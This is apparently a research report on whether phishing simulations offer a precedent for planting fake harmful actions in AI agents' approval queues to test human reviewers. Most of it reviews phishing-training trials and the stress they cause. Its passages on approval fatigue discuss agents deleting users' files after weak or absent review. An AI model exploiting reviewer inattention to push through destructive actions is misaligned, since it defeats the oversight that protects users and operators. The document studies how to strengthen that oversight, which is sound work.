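# Simulated phishing as a precedent for covertly testing the people who approve AI agents' actions

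## How phishing simulations work, and how an approval queue resembles them

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message posing as a bank, a supplier or a colleague, and tries to get the recipient to click a harmful link, open a file or type in a password. A phishing simulation is a fake phishing email that an organisation sends to its own staff to see how they respond. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 22% of businesses and 13% of charities said they had tested staff in the past year, for example with mock phishing.

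The same method could be used to test the people who approve AI agents' actions. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software, and many of them need a person's approval before they do something risky. An organisation could test whether those people really check what they approve by slipping a fake harmful action in among the real requests. Phishing simulations have been studied for nearly two decades, so they are the obvious place to look for what such tests achieve and what harm they do.

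### One simulation from start to finish

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, ran a fairly typical programme in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes it in unusual detail. On roughly one day a month, for eight months, the centre used a commercial platform to send one fake email to each of nearly 20,000 employees.

Whoever runs a simulation first picks a lure, the story used to get recipients to click. The centre used ten emails. Two were about a problem with the recipient's account or password, three about a shared work document, two about benefits such as holiday, two about matters like the dress code, and one about a traffic violation. The choice of lure greatly affects how many people click. Under 2% of recipients clicked in the email about an Outlook password, compared with nearly 31% in the one about vacation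 policy.

With commercial tools, much of the remaining work is filling in a form. In Microsoft's version, an administrator picks a technique, a message with a fake login page, the staff to target and the training to assign. Microsoft's *How to run attack simulations for your team* also lists the last steps before launch, including a test send and an option to deliver the email during each recipient's working hours.

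The security team has to exempt its fake phishing emails from the spam filter, because a good fake looks like phishing to the filter too. Microsoft's *Attack simulation training FAQ* tells customers to do this in every filter they use from another company. At San Diego, the researchers twice got the rules wrong for one group of staff, so the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's fake emails and the data had to be thrown away. Another wrong setting let Microsoft's scanner follow links in some of the emails automatically, and its visits looked like employees' clicks until the researchers removed every click from a Microsoft address. Even when the exemption works, the test measures only the staff and not the organisation's defences as a whole, because the filter might have stopped a real email with the same text.

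The platform logs what each person does with the email. The failure rate is the share of recipients who do what the email asks. At San Diego a click was enough to fail, but a simulation with a fake login page can instead count only the people who enter a password. The reporting rate is the share who flag the email to the security team. Microsoft's *Reports for Attack simulation training* lists many more recorded items, including whether the person deleted, forwarded or replied to the message, when they clicked, and from which browser, device and IP address. By default, Microsoft's tool puts anyone who fails two simulations in a row on a chart of "repeat offenders". Its reporting rate is incomplete because it does not count reports that staff send through another company's software.

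An employee who clicks lands on a web page that reveals the test and gives advice on spotting the next phishing email. This is called embedded training because the lesson is part of the test and appears as soon as someone fails. The San Diego researchers tried four versions. Each gave either general tips or comments on the email that had fooled the person, presented either as a page to read or as a series of questions. A fifth group, the control, took the same tests, but those who clicked saw only an error page, which let the researchers isolate the effect of the training. Staff who did not click knew that simulations took place, but nobody told them afterwards which emails had been fake.

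### Where embedded training came from

The method comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Kumaraguru and colleagues (2007), in *Protecting People from Phishing*, compared it in the laboratory with the security notices that companies were then sending to customers. Embedded training worked better. The fullest account of the reasoning is a doctoral thesis, Kumaraguru (2009), in *PhishGuru*. Advice about phishing already existed online, and it helped people who read it. In one small test, 14 people spent up to 15 minutes with such material, and the share of phishing websites that they took for genuine fell from 38% to 12%. (They also became far more suspicious of honest websites, which they misjudged 3% of the time before and 41% after. Anyone who plans to make reviewers more careful should remember that number.)

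It was hard to get people to read the advice because security is a secondary task for most users. People visit a bank's website to do their banking, not to inspect its encryption. Kumaraguru therefore delivered the lesson through users' email and timed it for the moment they made a mistake, on the principle that immediate feedback helps people learn. In a pilot, people who saw the lesson only after logging in to the fake website did not understand why they were being warned about links in emails, so the designers changed it to appear as soon as people clicked the link.

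Wombat Security Technologies took the system to market, and other companies followed. Ho and colleagues describe a multi-billion-dollar industry whose customers hope for better behaviour but also need to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends monthly simulations to all medium and large healthcare organisations. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) write in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that organisations mostly want simple metrics from the exercise rather than proper education. These motives would keep the practice going even if it taught nothing, so its popularity is poor evidence that it works. Large controlled trials have since found its teaching effect to be small or absent.

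### An approval queue

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space in its online storage. The agent lists the folders, finds one called "old-logs" and proposes to delete it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes how software can handle this. The software checks each proposed action against a policy. Listing folders is harmless, so it goes ahead. Deletion needs approval, so the software pauses the agent, saves its state and waits for a human reviewer, who can approve the action, edit it, or reject it with a reason that goes back to the agent. The actions waiting for review make up the approval queue.

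Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the guide to a similar toolkit, gives almost the same example. The agent reads a configuration file without approval and waits for approval only before deleting a log folder. An optional setting also lets the reviewer answer "trust", after which the software stops requesting approval for that tool for the rest of the session.

Some organisations may assign dedicated staff to review the queue. In software development, the reviewer is often the person who gave the agent its task, and the queue is a stream of prompts that interrupt their other work. Most of the evidence so far comes from the second arrangement.

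### Why approvals may not reflect real reading

To judge the deletion properly, the reviewer has to find out whether anything still uses the folder and whether a copy exists. An approval after five minutes of checking looks the same in the log as one made without checking, except perhaps for the time it took.

Approving by reflex is nearly always right, because nearly all proposals are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That figure alone shows little about whether users read the prompts, since careful readers would also approve almost every safe command. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of the agent's plans that users reject, but people can dislike a plan for reasons that rarely apply to a single command.

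The suspected habit is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with a thought experiment about two reviewers, one who gets five requests a day and one who gets five hundred. The first reads each request, but by the three-hundredth routine approval the second just keeps clicking and approves a malicious action. Practitioners describe something similar. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, the security chief of a financial technology company, says that agents produce dozens of code changes a day, maybe 99% of them fine, and that people approve them to get them done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both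 sell agents, have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

Inattention is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through without any prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains, so a reviewer can read the whole prompt and still approve a seriously harmful action.

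Some organisations also have a legal reason to care whether reviewers really assess an AI's output. UK law treats important decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, differently if no human had a meaningful part in them. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

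### How a planted proposal would test this

A planted proposal is a fake harmful action that an organisation puts into a real approval queue to see whether the reviewer rejects it. In the storage example, the organiser might add a request to delete the folder that holds the only backups of customer records, in the same format as the agent's real requests. The organiser knows the right answer to this request in advance, whereas the ordinary log doesn't include right answers. The catch rate is the share of planted proposals that reviewers reject or escalate. Organisers also need to count false rejections, which are harmless proposals that a reviewer rejects or escalates, because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate while blocking every harmless action.

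In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose tests of this kind, which they call "canaries". They suggest that an approver who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. The ICO, a regulator, suggests something similar in *Human review*, which lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one option for making sure that human review of AI decisions is meaningful.

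The closest thing to a large trial was a coding study that Anthropic ran in a test environment, not a live queue, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, caught the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. The overall rate deserves some caution, because the testers had no codebase of their own to lose and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most manual approvals with an automated check. A reviewer responsible for a live database may do a good deal better, but an organisation would have to measure the difference itself.

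### The two settings side by side

The parts of the two tests correspond closely.

| | Phishing simulation | Planted proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fake item | An email with a lure | A harmful action under an agent's name |
| Person under test | Anyone with a work mailbox | A reviewer |
| Failing | Clicking, or entering a password | Approving |
| Passing | Ignoring, deleting or reporting | Rejecting or escalating |
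| Main figures | Failure rate and reporting rate | Catch rate and false rejections |

The two settings differ more than the table shows, first in whether checking is the person's main job. A nurse who clicks on a fake email about holidays was trying to do something else, and could have passed the test by never opening the email. A reviewer has to decide on each proposal, because that is the job. This makes a planted proposal easier to justify than a phishing simulation, but it also makes a miss look much more like poor performance, which may affect the reviewer's record. The difference is smaller for developers who approve their own agent's commands. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, these users have to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time, so checking is a secondary task for them, as security is for someone reading email.

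Approval queues also differ from phishing simulations in volume. An employee at San Diego took eight tests in eight months. A reviewer who handles 200 proposals a day sees about 4,000 in a working month, so an organisation could plant ten fakes and still keep them to one in 400. It would learn more about that reviewer in a month than San Diego learned about any one employee in its whole study. But the reviewer meets each fake among many harmless items, and a monthly email does not reproduce that condition, so phishing results are a poor guide to how attention holds up over a shift. Review volumes may also fall. Anthropic now lets an automated check handle most actions by default and recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems, an arrangement in which reviewers would see fewer but more important proposals.

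Simulated phishing and a test in an approval queue also differ in what follows a mistake. The link in a simulated phishing email leads to a harmless page. In an approval queue, the reviewer's decision triggers the action, so approving a planted deletion deletes the folder unless the organiser has blocked it. Rejecting the deletion has effects too. In LangChain's design, the reviewer's reason goes back to the agent, which would then receive an objection to something it never proposed.

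The organisation can deal with this more easily in an approval queue than in email. Email passes through filters and scanners that other companies run, and San Diego lost data to both. The approval queue is the organisation's own software and already pauses every item for review. The organisation can therefore hold back any item, including a planted one that a reviewer has just approved, and know for certain that the reviewer saw it.

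## Whether failing a test makes staff more careful

Organisations that send fake phishing emails usually hope that people who click will be more careful next time, and an organisation that plants harmful proposals might hope the same of its reviewers. The best way to test this is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a lesson after failing. In the two largest such trials, each with more than 14,000 staff, the lesson changed the failure rate by only a percentage point or two. Staff who got the lesson did slightly better in one trial and worse in the other.

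### A small benefit at San Diego

The programme at UC San Diego Health was also a randomised trial. Ho and colleagues analysed data on 19,789 staff, who had been randomly assigned in roughly equal numbers to one of four versions of the lesson or to a control group that saw an error page. Each email went to some members of every group, so no group could look better just because its emails were easier.

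Across the ten emails, the failure rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. In a statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of failing (the share who fail divided by the share who do not) were 9.5% lower with training (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The benefit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to protect an organisation much.

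The effect of training also varied by email. A message about a login account fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1% of each trained group. A message about vacation policy, which an attacker would have more reason to send, fooled 31% of the control group and between 30% and 32% of each trained group.

One likely reason for the small effect is that few staff read the lesson, although it did reach people who would never have looked for security advice, as Kumaraguru intended. Depending on the version, between 37% and 51% of training sessions lasted zero seconds, which usually means the person closed the page at once (a few may have had browsers that blocked the timer). More than three quarters lasted under a minute. Staff completed only 24% of sessions by clicking the button at the end. They do not seem to have grown tired of the training, because they completed 23% of first sessions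 and 24% of later ones.

The 1.7-point average also includes many people who never saw a lesson. Only those who fail get one, and in a typical exercise about 10% of recipients failed. Over the whole eight months 56% of staff failed at least once, so a large share of the "trained" groups had no training. The effect on people who did see the lesson was presumably bigger. If a third of the trained groups had seen it by an average month, a gap of 1.7 points overall would mean a gap of about five points among those people. The overall figure is still the relevant one for an organisation deciding whether to run such a programme, because the method teaches only people who have just failed. Hundreds of San Diego employees avoided seven fake emails and so had no lesson before they clicked on the eighth.

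Among staff assigned the question-and-answer version, those who had completed a session had lower odds of failing later than those who had not (an odds ratio of 0.809). Among staff assigned the static pages, each additional completed session was associated with higher odds of failing (1.185). These results do not establish that interactive lessons teach people or that static ones harm them, because completion was not randomized. People who patiently answer every question in a security lesson may be the kind who inspect their emails anyway. And only people who keep failing can complete several sessions, so a high count partly reflects how easily someone is fooled, even in a model that adjusts for earlier failures.

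Ho and colleagues reply that if self-selection explained everything, people who finished a static page should also have done better afterwards, and they did not. This is a fair point but not decisive, because the people who finished each version may be different kinds of people. Finishing a static page took little more than reaching the button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive one meant answering every question.

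The version of the training hardly mattered in the cleaner comparison, between the randomised groups. On a simple average over the ten emails, the failure rate in each of the four trained groups was between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points lower than in the control group. Interactive lessons could still have a real advantage, because so few people finished one that it would barely show in a group's average. But an organisation would gain little by switching versions while most staff close the training page.

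The medical centre also required everyone to take an online security course once a year. Staff who had finished it within the past month fell for the fake emails about as often as staff who were overdue. This is weaker evidence than the trial because the comparison had no group that had never taken the course, but it gives little reason to think compulsory training would have done much better.

### A worse result in Zurich

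*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier study from ETH Zurich, found the opposite. The researchers worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT, which sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The main measure was stricter than at San Diego. It counted employees only if they went beyond clicking and took what the researchers call a dangerous action, which meant submitting a password or enabling macros, small programs inside a document that can install malicious software.

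Half of the participants then saw a training page, and the other half did not. A specialist firm had designed the page following recommendations from earlier research. It explained what had happened, pointed out the clues in the email and offered a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional.

The half with training took 2,730 dangerous actions (roughly 4.6% of the emails sent), and the half without took 2,155 (roughly 3.7%). The half with training also had more repeat clickers, 801 against 647. This pattern is what one would expect if the training page had caused the difference. Nobody sees the page before a first failure, so the two halves should contain similar numbers of people who never failed, and they did. The gap appeared among people who failed at least twice.

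After the trial, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and received 151 complete responses. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% chose "seeing the training web page made me feel safe", and 40% chose "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Perhaps the lesson made some of them less careful because they thought the page had just stopped a real attack, and so expected the company to catch their mistakes.

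This evidence is thin. Only some of the 151 people answered the questionnaire, and they may not be typical. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again. A false sense of security is a reasonable guess about the cause, but the trial does not establish it.

The same trial also tested warnings on the fake emails, and these worked far better. A third of the participants saw a short warning above each one that said it looked suspicious, another third saw a longer warning that listed the reasons, and the rest saw none. Participants without warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw the short warning and 893 for those who saw the long one. Either warning cut dangerous actions by about two thirds, and the extra detail made no significant difference.

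The real benefit is probably smaller. The company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, not on other messages that its filter found suspicious but let through, so someone who had already fallen for one could have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, a filter also flags legitimate emails, and people tend to stop noticing warnings that are usually wrong.

### Two trials that found no difference

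An older American trial, *Going Spear Phishing*, also failed to find a benefit. Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent three fake emails over seven months to 1,359 staff at an organisation in Washington, DC. Most of those who clicked saw a page of advice with coloured notes on the email that had fooled them. The control group saw a four-sentence notice that they had been phished, with no advice.

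Among people who had clicked on the first email, 34% of those given the advice clicked on the second, compared with 36% of those given only the notice. Among people who had not clicked on the first, the figure was 28%. The advice came in four versions, which stressed gains or losses for either the reader or colleagues, and the wording made no difference either. At this point the notice group had only 173 people, so the trial could have missed a benefit of several percentage points.

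Many participants closed the page without reading it, some because they thought it was part of the attack. One shut it down through the task manager and then wrote to the security team for instructions. Closing a strange page that opens after a suspicious link is sensible, but it means a lesson delivered this way may miss the people who have just become alert. In interviews afterwards, almost all the staff said they believed the company's firewall and security software kept malicious emails away from them, and most said they behaved differently at work than at home because of this. This fits the ETH researchers' guess about false security, although here the confidence came from technical defences rather than a training page.

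Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training given before the fake email. They randomly assigned 12,511 staff at an American financial technology company to video lectures with a quiz, the same videos plus interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. Each person then received one fake email within three months. The click rate was 10.5% among trained staff and 9.8% among untrained staff, a difference well within the range of chance.

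The paper's title overstates its evidence. The company had to train most of its staff for legal reasons, so the control group had only 462 people. With a group that small, the uncertainty is nearly three points in either direction, and the study could easily have missed a benefit the size of San Diego's. The study also didn't test embedded training, because staff were assigned the lesson regardless of whether they had failed. Training seemed to help more with the hardest emails than with the easy ones, by nine or ten points. But if the emails were spread evenly, fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard one, so this hint of a benefit needs another trial.

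Early results from modest samples have misled people in this field before. The poster *Does Phishing Training Work?* described a very similar trial with about 4,000 staff at an American financial technology firm. It concluded that "Training has an impact!" and gave the result that staff with interactive training reported 37% more fake emails than the control group. In the larger trial by Rozema and Davis, the interactive group reported 9.9% of the fake emails and the control group 8.9%, which is not a significant difference.

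### The favourable evidence

The early laboratory studies, such as Kumaraguru's, were much more encouraging. But Caputo and colleagues point out that Kumaraguru's participants were student volunteers who imagined how they would treat the emails, and that the researchers followed them for at most 28 days. The Washington trial left about 90 days between emails.

Later experiments were often small too. The 2021 review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* lists one with 36 people in which embedded training helped, one with 40 in which a game helped but standard training material did not, and one with 101 in which a video made no difference. Laboratory volunteers have come to take part in a study, and in one experiment they spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas at San Diego more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. The laboratory results are good evidence that people can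 learn to spot phishing when they pay attention, but poor evidence that they will pay attention at work.

Some studies in real workplaces also had favourable results. Kumaraguru and Sheng (2008), in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*, reported that the laboratory findings held up among employees of a Portuguese company. But Ho and colleagues note that this study compared people's performance over time, without a true control group. They also describe an analysis by Siadati and colleagues of eight months of tests on 19,000 employees, which found that training helped people recognise persuasive emails. That analysis used a statistical model instead of a randomised comparison.

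The most favourable recent result is from Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed just over 1,300 staff at 20 companies through 2024. All 20 belong to one European holding company and share its email and security systems, so they are closer to one organisation than to 20 independent ones. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to finish a short course before returning to normal work, an important difference from the ETH trial, where the training was optional. The share of fake emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

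There was no control group, though, and the emails changed during the year. One, disguised as a notification from a project-tracking tool, fooled 36% of its recipients, while several others fooled almost nobody. If the autumn emails were easier to spot, the failure rate could therefore halve even if nobody had learned anything. The lowest monthly figure, 2.8%, came in August, when many staff were on holiday.

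Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, and they credit the immediate feedback. This does not follow, because most people pass most tests, so most people who fail one will pass the next few anyway. In the ETH trial, 69% of the people who clicked did so only once, even though half of the participants had no training page.

The compulsory course may still have done some good. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the staff but about 25% of the failures. Perhaps the other employees had learned from the programme, or perhaps new employees do not yet know what a normal internal email looks like. A controlled trial could distinguish between these explanations. The closest study so far is a 2024 follow-up by Lain and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues cite as evidence that making the training mandatory does not make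 it more effective.

### Whether the lesson does harm

The ETH trial is the best evidence that embedded training can backfire, because chance decided who saw the training page. A newer study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), seems to support it. The study analysed 17 campaigns that a research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences in how likely people are to click. After allowing for these differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

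The researchers suspect that the programme emboldened employees by teaching them that clicking is harmless, since those who clicked landed on a friendly page and suffered no consequences. Consistent with this, the estimated effect was slightly larger for people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page than for those who dismissed it within ten seconds (8.0 points against 6.9).

But everyone who clicked at this university was sent to a training page, so the estimate compares people who clicked and got a lesson with people who did not click. An organisation that already sends fake emails needs to compare people who click and get a lesson with people who click and get none, which is not possible with these data. Hydari and colleagues also acknowledge that the higher estimate may still partly reflect lasting differences between people.

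Their results do suggest that the page's design could matter. The effect nearly disappeared when the page explained which emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and also urged people to report such messages. But with only 17 campaigns, it is hard to separate the page's design from everything else that changed between campaigns.

The San Diego trial, by contrast, had more people and an equally sound method, and it found a small benefit. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that training generally makes staff worse. More plausibly, an optional training page shown after a click does very little on average but does harm in some organisations, for reasons nobody has yet established.

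### Why the results differ

| Study | Staff | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, San Diego | 19,789 | Saw an error page after failing | 1.7 points fewer failures with training |
| Lain and colleagues, ETH Zurich | 14,733 | Saw no training page | About 1 point more dangerous actions with training |
| Caputo and colleagues | 1,359 | Saw a notice that they had been phished | No significant difference |
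| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Had no training before the test | No significant difference |
| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 | People who had not clicked | 1.4 to 7.1 points more clicks after a click and a lesson |
| Tóth and colleagues | About 1,300 | None | Unsafe actions halved over a year |

Much of the disagreement between studies arises because some had no untrained group for comparison. Failure rates vary so much from one lure to another that, without such a group, a fall over time is weak evidence that training worked. The large improvements come from studies without an untrained group, or from laboratory studies in which volunteers gave the lesson their full attention. Randomised workplace trials found small differences or none between trained and untrained staff.

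The trials also differed in what their control groups saw. At San Diego, the control group saw an error page and may never have realised that the email was a test. In Washington, the control group learned at once that they had been phished but got no advice. If people become more careful mainly because they find out that they were caught, training should have had a small benefit at San Diego and none in Washington, as it did. The 2024 follow-up by Lain and colleagues also fits this explanation, since a plain reminder that failing has consequences worked as well as the training. The main ETH result does not fit, because its control group also got no explanation after failing, yet did better than the people who got one.

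### Planted proposals as training

On this evidence, an organisation should not expect planted proposals to teach reviewers much. Measurement is more likely to be a good reason to plant them. However, approval queues differ from email in ways that could make the teaching more or less effective.

Getting the lesson to people should be easier with reviewers of AI agents' actions than with recipients of phishing tests. About 10% of recipients failed a typical San Diego test, whereas 86% of the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved the dangerous command. If reviewers in a live queue did anywhere near as badly, almost all of them would get the lesson within a few weeks. Their employer could also set aside time for it, because checking proposals is their job. That would solve the problem of people not seeing or reading the lesson, but no controlled trial has yet shown that a compulsory lesson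 changes what people do afterwards.

A false sense of security could be a bigger problem in reviewing agents' actions than it is in email. Suppose a reviewer approves a planted request to delete the only backups, then learns that it was a test and that the software blocked the deletion. The reviewer might reasonably conclude that a later safeguard catches mistakes, which is a dangerous belief if real requests have no such safeguard. The ETH questionnaire is too small to show how many people would draw that conclusion, but the organisation can easily tell reviewers that a real request would have gone through.

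The warnings in the ETH trial are a reason to put the help in the approval prompt itself, where the reviewer sees it before deciding. A prompt could state that a folder holds the only copy of its contents. This will not work if every prompt carries a warning. The ETH participants saw theirs on eight emails in 15 months, while a reviewer may see hundreds of approval prompts in a week, and each prompt is already a kind of warning. The organisation would need an automated check that flags a small number of proposals. To avoid the flaw in the ETH trial, the organisation should also show the warning on every real proposal that the check flags, including the harmless ones, so that reviewers do not learn to take it as a sign of a test.

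None of the trials can show whether being tested makes people more careful, because the control groups also received fake emails and staff generally knew that their employers sent such emails. The trials measure only what the lesson adds. Reviewers who know that any proposal might be a test could read more closely even if the lesson afterwards teaches them nothing. An organisation could then benefit from the tests alone, without building any training.

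An organisation that does want to teach this way can run its own trial. It would randomly assign half of its reviewers to get a lesson after each miss, plant the same proposals for both groups, and compare their later catch rates and false rejections.

The difficulty is getting a large enough sample. The organisation would need nearly 400 planted proposals in each half, or about 40 reviewers with ten each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. It would actually need more, because one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other. It would need about 6,000 in each half to detect an improvement as small as San Diego's at similar failure rates. Few companies have enough reviewers for that, so most could not tell whether a lesson with such a small effect was working.

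## What the tests cost in trust, stress and working time

Phishing simulations may teach staff very little, so they are only worth running if they do little harm and take up little working time. Critics say the tests damage trust between staff and management, upset the people who fail, and burden help desks with reports of harmless emails. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but the figures on stress come from volunteers, and those on working time come from single companies. The damage to trust is still mostly a prediction, and in surveys most staff say they approve of the tests.

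### The argument that tests damage trust

Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm (2020), in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, set out the argument most fully. Management may see a simulation as a test of the organisation, but employees feel personally tested. They may also feel that their employer is attacking them while they try to work. Someone who fails may feel tricked and worry about who knows about it.

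When an employee types a password into a criminal's login page, the security team can limit the damage if the employee reports it quickly. Volkamer and colleagues describe two ways simulations could keep employees from reporting. Some people will hide the mistake for fear of the consequences. Others will take the real attack for another test and say nothing, because they assume the system has already logged their failure. An employer can promise not to punish people who fail tests, but staff cannot reliably tell a test from an attack, so the promise has to cover real attacks too.

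Failing could also affect how people handle later emails. People who believe they can do a security task are more likely to do it, and a failed test may weaken that belief. Someone who decides that phishing is impossible to recognise may leave real invoices unpaid and customers' questions unanswered, or start to report every doubtful message. The help desk then falls behind on the reports, and people who wait too long for a reply may open the message anyway and not bother to report the next one.

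Most of this is inference from general research on how people behave towards security. The point about help desks is better supported, since Volkamer and colleagues had seen several organisations abandon or cut back a campaign because the reports overwhelmed the staff who had to answer them.

### Stress and confidence after a test

*Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure stress and confidence straight after a simulation. In January 2023, a manufacturing company sent each of its more than 16,000 employees one of three fake emails, unannounced. In total, 4,520 employees clicked, and 3,034 reported the email with a button in their email program. The researchers immediately invited both groups to fill in a questionnaire, and 309 of those who had clicked and 99 of those who had reported the email did so.

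Falling for a simulated phishing email probably raised people's stress a little, but much of the gap that Schöps and colleagues found between those who clicked and those who reported the email seems to come from people who were pleased to have spotted the fake. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had clicked rated their current stress at 5.40 on average, compared with 3.39 for those who had reported. The gap is too large to be chance, and Schöps and colleagues conclude that the campaign raised the stress of people who fell for it. But the first group rated their stress on an average working day at 5.50 and the second at 4.81, so those who clicked were about as stressed as usual, while those who reported were calmer than usual. When asked to compare their stress with the moment before, the first group did report a slight rise and the second a slight fall.

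The people who had clicked were also less confident about handling phishing, with an average of 3.56 out of 5 compared with 4.1. Nobody measured their confidence before the test, so the click may have lowered it, or less confident people may have been more likely to click. Some written comments support the first explanation. Of the 196 people who had clicked and left a usable comment, 18 described a loss of confidence, and one had been sure of recognising phishing emails until that moment. Losing confidence isn't obviously harmful, since a person who has just fallen for a fake was perhaps too confident. Two of the 21 employees the researchers interviewed considered it a benefit.

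Averages can also hide a few people who are badly upset by the test. One employee who had clicked wrote of now feeling "worthless within the company". It is hard to say how common such reactions were, because only about 7% of the people who clicked and 3% of those who reported the email answered the questionnaire. The most upset may have been especially likely to answer, or they may have closed the page at once. Some people may have mistaken the questionnaire for another trick.

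A survey at a German university hospital had a higher response rate and found stronger reactions. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports the responses of staff who had tried to log in on a fake page during a simulation sent to about 7,000 email accounts. The 530 volunteers were 28.8% of those invited. Of these volunteers, 60% had felt at least moderately scared, 41% ashamed, 36% guilty and 25% hostile.

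The hospital had tried to be gentle. The page that revealed the test told people that they were anonymous and would face no professional consequences, and the works councils, which represent the staff, had approved the exercise. A harsher programme might well upset people more. But the questionnaire covered only those four negative feelings, so it could not have picked up relief or gratitude. More than half of the volunteers felt no hostility, and some of the fear was probably a sensible response to the thought of having just given a password to a criminal.

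Neither survey can separate the effect of failing from the effect of what the employer does next. An experiment by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, compared three responses to a failure: a compulsory training course, a brief training message, and the loss of a performance payment. All three made participants less likely to fall for phishing. But the compulsory course and the lost payment also made them more anxious, increased their mental workload and seemed less fair, and the course hurt their performance on the task. The brief message had none of these side effects. An organisation can therefore avoid some of the harm by keeping its response light, although an experiment with performance payments only roughly resembles a job.

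### Whether staff resent the tests

Schiller, Adamsky and colleagues (2024), in *Employees' Attitudes towards Phishing Simulations*, surveyed 757 employees and interviewed 22 at a multinational company that had run simulations for more than 12 months. They found no evidence that staff felt attacked, and 86.9% had a positive or very positive attitude to the tests. If simulations did make staff feel attacked, resentment should be easy to find in a company that had run them for that long.

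The manufacturing company's staff were nearly as favourable. Of the 268 people who left usable comments, 84% considered the campaign effective, as did 82% of those who had clicked. All 21 interviewees were positive. Tolsdorf and colleagues also cite the 2024 study by Lain and colleagues as one in which staff generally took the tests well.

These results are evidence against the idea that simulations usually damage relations at work, but they don't rule out damage in particular cases. People who resent a programme may be less willing to answer questions about it, and those who do answer may feel they should speak well of their employer's measures. Some programmes have also gone badly wrong. Tolsdorf and colleagues describe an earlier campaign in a European hospital that was cut short after a staff backlash and complaints from a union, and particular emails have caused public rows.

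Approval also differs from trust and from readiness to admit a mistake, and none of these surveys measured either of those both before and after a programme. An employee can think simulations are a good idea and still keep quiet after falling for a real attack. There is a little evidence of this risk. *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?* (Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Distler in which people who had interacted with simulated phishing emails sometimes felt ashamed and took no action.

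Schwab and colleagues tested another of the predictions, that some staff will click on purpose in protest. They asked 793 people to imagine reviewing a draft campaign at their company. The drafts differed in whether staff had consented, whether the email promised money, and the consequences for clicking. Harsh consequences such as dismissal made the campaign less acceptable, but none of the differences significantly affected how likely people said they were to click deliberately. This is mildly reassuring, though people may behave differently when the email is real and the employer is their own.

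The manufacturing company's interviews suggest that simulated phishing can also discourage staff from warning each other. Eight of the 21 employees thought staff should not talk about a campaign while it was running, because warnings would spoil the test. In a real attack, a colleague's warning is one of the best protections a company has. If staff learn from a test to keep quiet about suspicious emails, the test has done harm, even if they are happy with it.

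### Preparation and extra reports

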